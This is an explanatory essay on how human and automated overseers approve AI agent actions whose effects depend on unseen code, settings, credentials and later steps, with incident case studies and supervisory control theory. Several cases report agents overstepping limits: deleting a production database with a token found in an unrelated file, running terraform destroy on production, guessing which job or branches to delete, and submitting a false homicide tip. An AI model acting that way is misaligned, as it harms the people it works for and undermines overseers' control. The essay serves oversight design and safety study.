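# Approving AI actions whose consequences depend on components the overseer cannot see

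## What is an overseer approving when it signs off one step?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages. Much of this work is programming. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a count of more than 450,000 agent-written pull requests (bundles of proposed changes to a codebase) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Because an agent's mistakes affect real systems, most products make it stop at certain points and wait for permission. Such a point is an approval gate, and the person or automated system that allows or refuses the action is the overseer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent is running.

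An overseer decides based on a view, which is everything the product displays plus anything the overseer looks up before answering. The action's result also depends on many hidden components, which are things outside the view that affect it, such as code, data, settings, credentials, later steps or other agents.

### Three approval gates

In code review, the oldest of the common gates, the overseer reads a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, usually with a little of the unchanged code around them. The diff leaves out the rest of the codebase, including any code that calls the changed lines. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) sorts the problems that reviewers raise by where the evidence for them lies: in the changed lines, in unchanged code in the same file, or in other files that depend on the changed ones. Reviewers do look outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag,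 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named an existing item that the change had not touched, such as a function already defined in another file. The true share is probably higher, because the counting method misses many such references. Omissions are harder to spot, because a diff doesn't show a file that the author forgot to change. Reviewers quoted in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) complain of this, and 37.7% reported difficulty judging the overall impact of a change that spans several files.

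Plan approval comes before any code exists. In the plan modes of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the agent reads the codebase and describes the changes it intends to make, and the overseer accepts the plan or sends it back. The description omits the eventual code and any constraint the agent failed to find. One of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent can also depart from a plan after it is accepted. A third interviewee had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry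 it out. Plan mode may also fail to prevent the agent from changing files before approval. According to xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation, the company's coding agent blocks its editing tools until the plan is approved but does not block the shell, the command line through which an agent can also write files.

With tool-call gating, the overseer approves or rejects a single command or request. This is the usual form of approval in the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, and it shows the overseer the least. Some prompts offer little more than a choice to allow the action or not, while others print the raw command. Tool-call gating is used well beyond programming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. The overseer is now often an automated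 reviewer, a separate AI model that decides in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this is the default for interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code.

How much a tool call reveals depends on the tool. A file edit contains its whole change, as *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes, but a shell command can start a program whose behaviour appears nowhere in the command text. The call may also leave out much of what the agent did beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends an action to review only when the agent asks to cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted space in which it works freely. Everything the agent did inside the sandbox to prepare for that action ran without a separate decision.

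### A constructed example: clean.sh staging

In this invented example, a small company keeps two databases, a live one with customers' orders and a test one with made-up records. An engineer asks an agent to tidy up the test data. The agent looks around the project and asks for permission to run "clean.sh staging". "clean.sh" is a script, and "staging" is a common name for a test copy of a system. The overseer sees the command and the engineer's request. What happens next depends on four facts the overseer can't see.

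| Hidden fact | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| What the script does | Deletes records over thirty days old | Empties every table |
| Which database "staging" points to | The test database | The live database, since a settings change last week |
| What the agent's credential permits | Deleting from the test database only | Deleting from both databases |
| What a nightly job uses to rebuild the team's reference dataset | A separate archive | Whatever is left in the test database |

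Four facts with two possible values each make sixteen situations, and the overseer sees the same thing in all of them. The command does lasting harm in six. In four of these, "staging" points to the live database and the credential permits deletion there, so even the milder script removes customers' old orders. In the other two, the script empties the test database and the nightly job then replaces a good reference dataset with an empty one. The remaining ten do no lasting damage. For instance, the command fails if it goes to the live database with a credential that has no rights there.

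An overseer who confirms any one of the four favourable facts still leaves at least one harmful combination possible. A careful reviewer would probably open the script first, but even if it turns out to be the mild version, two harmful combinations remain possible.

### Four kinds of hidden component

*Dependencies* are the code and data that the action draws on, like the contents of clean.sh. Wu and colleagues give a similar real example. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean && make", a routine command that runs instructions from a file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the Makefile's cleaning step deletes only build files that can be regenerated, but in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history.

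*Environment* covers live state, settings and credentials. In this case, it includes the database behind the name "staging" and the rights attached to the agent's credential. These can change without altering anything the agent or the overseer has already read. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that reads in a shop's settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify. An overseer checking that answer against the agent's record of the file would have agreed.

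*Later steps* are whatever happens to the result afterwards, such as the nightly rebuild. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is unremarkable. The hidden component is a later step (the sending) if the overseer is reviewing the copying, and a dependency (the origin of the file's contents) if the overseer is reviewing the sending.

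*Other agents or people acting at the same time* can make an action harmful when it would have been harmless by itself. While the request to run clean.sh waits for an answer, a second agent might rewrite the script. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two agents work on a shop's price list. One adds a cache, a stored copy of recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. The other adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database without clearing the cache. Each change is correct alone, and the two merge without a conflict, but together they make the shop quote 100 after the price has fallen to 80.

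It is unclear how common such clashes are. When Xia and colleagues built tasks around them, 105 of 108 runs failed after merging, but in 834 runs on pairs of real, already reviewed changes, they found one failure. They suggest that development and review had already made those changes compatible, and they do not offer the constructed rate as an estimate for ordinary work. Agents can also interfere with each other through shared tools. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a sub-agent that replaced the system's copy of Git, the version-control program, and later checks in the same environment used the replacement. Giving each agent a private copy of everything would help, but *CoAgent* (2026) notes that much live state, including production databases, cannot be copied this way.

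The kinds sometimes overlap. If a colleague points "staging" at a different database during the wait, that is both a change to the environment and a simultaneous action. The label matters little, because the kinds are mainly useful as a list of places to look.

### Three ways to approve something harmful

Suppose the overseer allows clean.sh and the customers' orders disappear. The overseer may not have looked. One developer told Felder and colleagues that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five of the ten people interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result later. Alternatively, the overseer may have had the script open on the screen and mistaken the line that empties every table for something milder. Or the overseer might have had no way to know, because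 nothing in the view distinguished the harmful situation from a harmless one.

One way to tell whether a mistaken approval was due to the overseer or to the information they were shown is to imagine a reader with perfect judgement and unlimited time who sees the same information. If that reader would have caught the problem, the overseer's attention or judgement was at fault. If that reader would also have had to guess, the information was inadequate.

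In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers decided whether to approve requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact command details, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier events approved 32.5%. The second group had the facts needed to catch every violation, so its unsafe approvals came from inattention or misjudgement. Missing facts plausibly explain much of the difference between the two groups. Each group had only twenty people, so the figures are approximate.

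The line between what an overseer cannot see and what it did not check is not always sharp. If clean.sh was one click away and the overseer never opened it, the overseer did not look. But however far it looks, there may be more it has not seen. The script may call other scripts, "staging" may be defined in a settings file on a server the overseer has no right to read, and the nightly job may belong to a team the overseer has never had reason to notice. Every overseer has to stop checking at some point and give an answer. The subject here is what that answer is worth when it depends on facts the overseer had not reached, however careful it was.

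### What makes an approval sound

An approval rule is sound if it never allows a harmful action in any situation consistent with its stated assumptions. An assumption is a condition on the hidden components, such as "staging points to the test database". In symbols, let *s* be any situation consistent with the assumptions, *v(s)* the overseer's view in *s*, and *r* the rule, which maps each view to "allow" or "refuse". The rule is sound if, for every such *s*, *r(v(s))* = allow only when the action is harmless in *s*.

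The rule's only input is the view. In the clean.sh case, all sixteen situations produce the same view, so the rule must return the same answer for all of them. With no assumptions, six of the sixteen are harmful, and the only sound answer is to refuse. If we assume that "staging" points to the test database and that the script deletes only old records, four situations remain, none of them harmful, and allowing the command becomes sound. Allowing it is also sound if we assume instead that the credential reaches only the test database and that the nightly job rebuilds from the archive. The overseer can then allow the command without knowing what the script does or where "staging" points.

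Soundness depends on the worst permitted situation, not the usual one. If an overseer approves clean.sh every Friday for a year without incident, that doesn't show the approvals were sound, because the overseer may have been lucky each time. A sound approval can also end in disaster if one of its assumptions was false. This makes the definition easy to abuse, since an overseer can make the approval sound just by assuming that clean.sh is harmless. The approval's soundness then depends entirely on that assumption, so somebody must have grounds for it.

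Refusing everything satisfies the definition without any assumptions, because a rule that allows nothing allows nothing harmful. It also blocks the ten harmless situations along with the six harmful ones, so the engineer's test data never gets tidied. Refusal can also do harm that soundness does not measure, for example by delaying an urgent security repair. Experimenters therefore need a second measure. Hossain and colleagues report how many legitimate requests people approved as well as how many unsafe ones, because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. In one of their tests, Wu and colleagues pair each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and the same command but a harmless program behind it. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins.

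An overseer may also refuse an action because it is harmful or because the overseer cannot tell whether it is. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software separates the two cases by returning "unknown" when its record of events is incomplete, though in the cautious setting they tested, the gate blocks both. Anthropic explains that the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocks some actions for the second reason. By default, it blocks a forced delete of a whole directory if the command names the target only through a variable whose value came from earlier command output, which the reviewer never receives. The block lifts when the user names the exact path or the agent writes it into the command. The reviewer then has the location of the delete, but still no information about what else depends on the files there.

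## Which unseen parts have turned ordinary changes into failures?

The clean.sh case was a thought experiment, but similarly routine requests, such as a software update or the removal of duplicate servers, have led to real losses. For each of the five cases below, it helps to know what someone proposed, what an approver could see, whether anyone approved it, which hidden component determined the outcome, and what one extra fact would have changed the decision.

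### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. The proposed change was new code for Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

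The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting sent with an order. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers that had the new code, but it still started Power Peg on servers that had only the old code.

Knight's staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody approved the installation. No second technician checked it, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to. A reviewer who had read only the new code would have had little reason to object, since the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly on 1 August.

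On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. That function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders without limit. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

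The loss depended on several hidden facts at once. If Knight had used a new flag, the server without the new code would presumably have ignored it, and if the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have stopped once each order was filled. The easiest of these facts to check was which version of the code each server was running. The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event. A second technician would have had to check the servers themselves, because rereading the code would not have shown that one server lacked it.

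Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", starting at about 8:01. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would still have had to work out why the error referred to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

The repair went wrong for the same reason as the installation. While the router was still sending orders, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural response when a system fails just after an update. The older version on those servers also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so more servers began to malfunction. Anyone deciding whether to remove the new code needed to know what the old version did with the flag.

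### The state file in Grigorev's cleanup

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, writing as alexeyondata, he describes the evening of 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to set up a website unrelated to the platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The work relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Terraform's state file records the real servers and databases it manages, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in that file.

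Grigorev had put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

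The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates through AWS's command line. It argued that Terraform had created these resources, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev saw the command, thought the argument logical and let the agent proceed. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

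Before the swap, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. Grigorev had no list of what it was about to delete. Terraform normally prints one and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline records a command with "auto-approve", an option that skips the question. He would probably have caught the mistake if he had seen a list, because a list of resources had made him stop about an hour earlier. Unfamiliarity with Terraform doesn't explain why he didn't stop this time, since he says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches it.

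Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after the old state file had been restored. An overseer who had learned from the first error to check that the production state file was in place would have found it and allowed the command.

Grigorev had also assumed that the nightly backups would survive the loss of the database, but the automated snapshots disappeared with it. An overseer who believes that good backups exist will reasonably ask for less evidence before allowing a deletion, so this false belief may have led him to ask for less evidence before the command ran. AWS staff eventually found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored the database 24 hours after it was deleted. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, reads every plan himself and no longer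 lets agents run Terraform commands.

### The token in the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of what followed. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request that erased the production database and its backups.

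Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane describes no point at which anyone could have allowed or refused it. The request contained Railway's address, the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". An attentive approver might well have refused it, since deleting storage was an odd remedy for a credential problem. But if the task had called for deleting a staging volume, the request would have looked the same except for the identifier, which few people would recognise. The approver would have needed to look up which environment the volume belonged to.

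The token's authority was also hidden. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had left it in a file, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including the power to delete production storage. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known this.

Crane also claims that every Railway token has this much power. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes this on Railway's behalf, pointing out that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He concedes that the process for creating them did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its job required, but a narrower one might not have saved the database. The types Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it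 can perform. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete its storage.

The consequences also depended on how the request was made. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Someone who knew only the website would have expected time to undo the API deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, reports that the 48-hour delay now applies to the API too. Railway also recovered the data after Crane published his post, which describes a business running on a three-month-old backup.

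When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything it has just done, but the error it describes at least fits the facts.

### Guessed targets in Anthropic's incident log

Smaller mistakes of this kind are rarely described publicly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes several examples adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

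Anthropic uses the example to illustrate what its automated reviewer is supposed to block, and does not say whether anyone approved the attempt. An approver would have seen a request to cancel a job and a command that cancelled one, which seem to match. The outcome depended on whose job it was, and the owner's name beside the identifier would probably have shown that.

How much was hidden depends on who was approving. The user knew which job they meant and might have spotted a wrong name in the prompt. The automated reviewer doesn't receive command output. Anthropic acknowledges that, if the user never named the job, the reviewer therefore can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a search from one it made up. The company accepts this limitation to protect the reviewer from instructions that might be planted in the output.

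A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a version-control system. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. An automated reviewer would not have known which the user meant, though the word "local" in the request would have made it clear. A user looking at the same command would have known what they wanted but could not necessarily tell which branches the pattern would match.

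The log also includes an agent's attempt to run migrations, which change the structure of a database's tables, on a production database. Anthropic describes this in one line, attributes it to the agent taking more initiative than the user intended, and doesn't report what anyone saw or approved. Running a migration on a test copy is routine, and the command often takes the database's address from a settings file, so its text may be the same for a test copy and a production database. An approver would have needed to know which database the command would change.

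### A police form in a web test

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers several kinds of action on real systems, including US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. More details of one incident became public because the Philadelphia police commented on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the false tip to 18 July, during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out.

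One of those pages was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. No source mentions anyone reviewing the message before the model sent it.

The instructions written beforehand were the closest thing to an approval. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, they barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". In effect, they gave permission in advance for every page, although whoever wrote them could not know which pages would come up. The ban on purchases suggests that the writers knew the pages were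 live, but they had not allowed for a form that went to homicide investigators.

That fact was plain from the page, so an overseer who had seen the page and the proposed message together would have had good reason to refuse. The people who gave permission were unaware of it only because they decided before the page was chosen.

Anthropic also had no control over what happened to the message afterwards. The police department's system marked it as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considers the impact minimal across all the cases it found, but it has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

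The company regards four earlier incidents as considerably more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Attacking a simulated computer is an ordinary part of such a test. Whoever let these tests start needed to know whether the machines could reach the internet.

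### The cases by kind of hidden component

These incidents show how hidden components turn ordinary actions into failures, but not how often. We know about them because a regulator investigated, an owner wrote about a loss or a company searched its own records. Cleanups that go well don't get written up. The closest thing to a total for comparison comes from Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents, which found no further case as serious as the original four. But the search covered one type of harm, largely in tests and training, and an earlier search had missed one of the four.

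Hindsight also makes the missing fact look easier to find than it was. Nobody at Knight had an obvious reason to ask about a function that had been out of use for nine years. But an overseer can routinely ask some of the useful questions without suspecting a particular fault, such as which version is on each machine, what a command will delete, or who owns the target.

The table groups the cases by the kinds of hidden component introduced earlier. Dependencies were also decisive in two well-known failures that did not involve AI agents, the loss of the Ariane 501 rocket in 1996 and the XZ backdoor of 2024. None of the cases resulted only from a conflict between people or agents working at the same time. Grigorev's comes closest, because he handed over the old state file while the agent was still deleting duplicates.

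| Hidden component | Case | Did anyone approve? | Fact that would probably have changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency: old code | Knight's removal of the new code | Staff chose it during the emergency | The old version also responded to the flag |
| Dependency: state file | Grigorev's "terraform destroy" | Yes, by letting it run | The list of resources to be deleted |
| Environment: software on a server | Knight's installation | No | One server still had the old code |
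| Environment: storage and token | PocketOS deletion | No | The volume held production data |
| Environment: shared computers | "Cancel my job" | Not recorded | The owner of the job |
| Environment: database connection | Attempted migration | Not recorded | The database was the production one |
| Environment: network access | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Staff allowed the tests as simulations | The machines could reach the internet |
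| Later step: handling by the recipient | Philadelphia police tip | Only through general instructions | The form went to homicide investigators |

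## When can an approval based on a partial view be sound?

In most of these cases, one more fact would probably have changed the decision. Without that fact, no approval rule can block every harmful action and still allow every harmless one. Suppose an action is harmless in situation *s* and harmful in situation *t*, and the overseer's view is the same in both. The rule must either allow the action in both situations, which makes it unsound, or refuse it in both, which blocks a harmless action in *s*.

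This holds however sophisticated the rule is. Ten reviewers who vote after reading the same screen are still using one view. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because the chance of allowing the action is the same in *s* and *t*. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to the gates and filters around AI agents.

Take two of the sixteen situations behind "clean.sh staging" in which the script deletes only old records. In one, "staging" points to the test database. In the other, it points to the live database, and the agent's credential permits deletion there. The overseer can tell them apart by looking up which database "staging" points to, but not by reading the script, which is identical in both. More information helps make an approval sound only when it separates a harmful situation from a harmless one that would otherwise look the same.

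The most permissive sound rule is to approve an action if it would be harmless in every situation that could produce the overseer's view, and to refuse it otherwise.

### Supervisors that see only some events

Approvals usually come in a series, so an overseer can use what it learned at one step to judge the next. Control engineers have studied such problems since the 1980s in supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced for systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving.

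The system under control is the *plant*, and engineers describe it by the sequences of events it could produce. A *supervisor* watches the plant and, after each event it sees, decides which events may come next. The plant then generates the next event spontaneously from those the supervisor has allowed (Tong and Cai, 2026, *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*). An approval gate is similar, since the overseer allows or refuses actions but the agent chooses which to propose. The *specification* is the set of sequences the designers will accept.

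The supervisor can't see or block every event. Someone overseeing an agent can often neither see nor block a colleague's change to a settings file. They may see a nightly job in a log but be unable to control it.

A specification is *controllable* if no event that the overseer cannot block can turn an acceptable sequence into an unacceptable one. Suppose an overseer can see everything but cannot block the nightly job that rebuilds the reference dataset. A specification that accepts emptying the test database, but not the rebuild that follows, is not controllable, so the overseer would have to refuse to let the database be emptied.

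Two sequences are lookalikes if they become identical once you erase the events the supervisor can't see. A specification is *observable* if, for any two acceptable lookalikes and any blockable event that could follow both, the event is acceptable after one exactly when it is acceptable after the other. In symbols, if *K* is the specification and *P* erases the unseen events, then whenever *s* and *s′* are in *K* and *P(s)* = *P(s′)*, a blockable event *e* that can follow both must satisfy *se* ∈ *K* if and only if *s′e* ∈ *K*. This applies the earlier argument about identical views to whole histories.

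*On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) and *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations* (Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues, 1988) show when a supervisor with a partial view can enforce a specification exactly. If the specification contains at least one sequence and is prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable, the supervisor can do so if and only if the specification is controllable and observable.

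The theorem concerns supervisors that allow all acceptable behaviour and nothing else. If a specification fails the test, a supervisor may still keep the plant safe by also blocking some acceptable behaviour. Tong and Cai also point out that neither property implies the other, so an overseer with a perfect view may still face events it can't stop.

### Repairing a specification with one sensor

A smaller version of the clean.sh case has only two events. In event *m*, a colleague points "staging" at the live database, and in event *r*, the agent runs the script. The overseer can block *r* but cannot see or block *m*. Suppose each event happens at most once, *m* never follows *r*, and the agent's credential works on both databases. The plant then has four possible sequences: nothing happens, *m* alone, *r* alone, or *m* followed by *r*. Only the last is harmful, so the specification contains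 the other three.

This specification is controllable, because the only event the overseer can't block is *m*, and *m* alone does no harm. But it isn't observable, because before the script runs, the overseer can't tell whether *m* has happened, and *r* is acceptable only if it hasn't. If the overseer allows *r*, the script will sometimes run on the live database, and if it refuses, the script never runs.

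Suppose a sensor notifies the overseer whenever someone changes what "staging" points to. The colleague can still make the change and the overseer still can't prevent it, but the two histories no longer look the same to the overseer. The specification is now observable, and the overseer can enforce it by allowing the script until a notification arrives and refusing it afterwards. If notifications sometimes get lost, the overseer again can't always tell the two histories apart.

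The sensors have to report the events that the approval depends on. Su's lecture slides, *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, give an example in which two cars drive through four sections of track in a warehouse and must never be in the same section at the same time, except the fourth. At first, sensors report when a car enters the first section and when it enters the fourth. A supervisor can then prevent collisions with one traffic light, at the first section. Su next moves the second sensor from the fourth section to the third. The number of sensors is the same, but the same design procedure now produces no supervisor. Su leaves the reason as homework. Presumably, the sensors no longer show when the first car has left the third section, so a supervisor could never safely let the second car in.

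Similarly, the identifier in the PocketOS request distinguished one volume from another, but not production from staging.

### Why there may be no most permissive supervisor

If a specification fails the test, the designers have to settle for a smaller set of sequences, ideally the largest one that a supervisor can safely enforce. Such a set exists when the supervisor sees every event, but with a partial view there may be several candidates and no single largest one.

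To see why, change the example so that the agent is the one who might point "staging" at the live database. The overseer can give or withhold permission to edit the settings, but if it gives permission, it isn't told when the agent uses it. There are two safe policies:

- Let the agent edit the settings, and never let it run clean.sh.
- Forbid edits to the settings, and let it run clean.sh.

Each policy allows something that the other forbids. A policy that allowed everything either one allows would let the agent redirect "staging" unseen and then run the script on the live database. So neither policy is the most permissive, and someone has to decide which work matters more.

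Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, trace the problem to the test for observability, which compares only those lookalikes that the policy itself accepts. Under the second policy, the agent never edits the settings, so the test leaves out what happens if clean.sh runs after an edit. The combined policy allows that history, so the test then has to include it.

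Stricter tests do give a unique answer. One, *normality*, in effect lets a supervisor block only events that it can see. Cai and colleagues propose a less strict test, *relative observability*, which compares lookalikes across a fixed larger set of sequences and generally permits more than normality does. In the clean.sh example, both tests select the first policy, so getting a unique answer means the script never runs. Tong and Cai found that supervisors that can force an event to happen, such as an emergency shutdown, generally have no single most permissive version under partial observation either.

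### Several gates with separate views

Large organisations often divide oversight. One team might review changes to settings while another approves scripts, and neither sees the other's queue. Cieslak and colleagues considered several controllers in 1988, and later work showed how much harder the problem is with several controllers than with one.

*Decentralized Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2005) describes a system that produces either event *a* followed by *b*, or *b* followed by *a*, where the task is to recognise the first order. One observer sees only *a* and the other sees only *b*. Each reports the same event in both cases, so even someone who collects both reports can't tell which order occurred. Suppose *a* is a change that points "staging" at the live database and *b* is a run of clean.sh. Customers then lose their records only if *a* comes first. Timestamps from a shared clock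 would solve this problem, but Tripakis notes that giving local monitors synchronised clocks is often impractical.

If finite-state machines can describe both the plant and the specification, a computer can always work out whether a single observer's observations are enough. Tripakis (2001; journal version 2004), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that with two or more observers the problem is undecidable, even if they send everything they saw to a central point. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every plant and specification, though it may still be possible to analyse a particular system. The proof relies on histories of unlimited length, so if a workflow has a fixed maximum number of steps, a computer could in principle check every case.

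The problem can remain undecidable even when the gates report very little. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) shows this for two gates that each send a single yes or no, where the system gives a positive answer only if they disagree. Few people would build an approval system like that. The problem is decidable for the two natural designs, where any gate can veto or any gate can allow.

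But a veto design may still fail the test. Tripakis gives the condition for vetoes to block every unacceptable history and no acceptable one: in every unacceptable history, at least one gate must see something it would never see in an acceptable one. The earlier invoice case does not meet this condition if different gates review copying and sending. The first gate sees raw invoice rows go into report.csv, which is fine if the file stays inside the company. The second sees report.csv go to the auditor, which is fine if the file contains only totals. Neither gate can veto its step without also blocking legitimate work, although someone who saw both records could catch the violation.

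### Keeping a list of what is still possible

The theorem tests a whole specification, but an overseer also needs a way to decide each request. One cautious method is to keep a list of every situation consistent with what the overseer has seen so far. After each step, the overseer replaces the listed situations with all those they could lead to, then removes any that conflict with the latest observation. The overseer approves an action only if it is safe in every situation on the list.

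Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* to protect programs that learn by trial and error. Their *shield* removes unsafe actions before the program chooses one. An action that does no immediate harm can still fail the shield's test, because the program must also have a way to stay safe afterwards, whatever it observes next. They mention switching on a light, which is useful and usually safe, but not during a gas leak.

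A shield needs a model of which changes are possible, but not their probabilities. An overseer can therefore use one when they know that a colleague could edit a settings file but not how often that happens. If the only goal is to avoid bad states, including changes that never occur makes the shield more restrictive but no less safe, but leaving out a change that can occur removes the guarantee.

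For clean.sh, the list starts with sixteen situations. Six are harmful, so the overseer can't allow the command without looking something up. If "staging" points to the test database, eight situations remain and two are harmful. Reading the script then leaves four. If the script deletes only old records, all four are harmless and the overseer can allow the command without checking the credential or the nightly job. If the script empties every table, the overseer must also check the nightly job. If "staging" points to the live database instead, the overseer needs to check only the credential.

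An overseer that checks the database first can allow the command in all ten harmless situations and never needs more than three of the four facts, while one that checks the credential first may need all four. The list can also grow again, because a colleague might edit the settings after the overseer has looked.

Carr and colleagues also gave some learning programs the list without the filter. The list helped these programs learn faster, but they still took unsafe actions while learning. An overseer that knows which situations are possible still needs a firm rule for what to do about them.

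The rule may be too strict. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield designed only to avoid bad states can end up blocking every action, so they used shields that also keep the program out of states from which it can no longer reach its goal.

### Accepting some chance of harm

Few people can rule out every situation in which an ordinary command would cause harm, so a company that strictly followed the cautious procedure might approve very little. In practice, many approvals are bets that the command will probably do no harm. An overseer can use simple arithmetic to work out when such a bet is worth taking.

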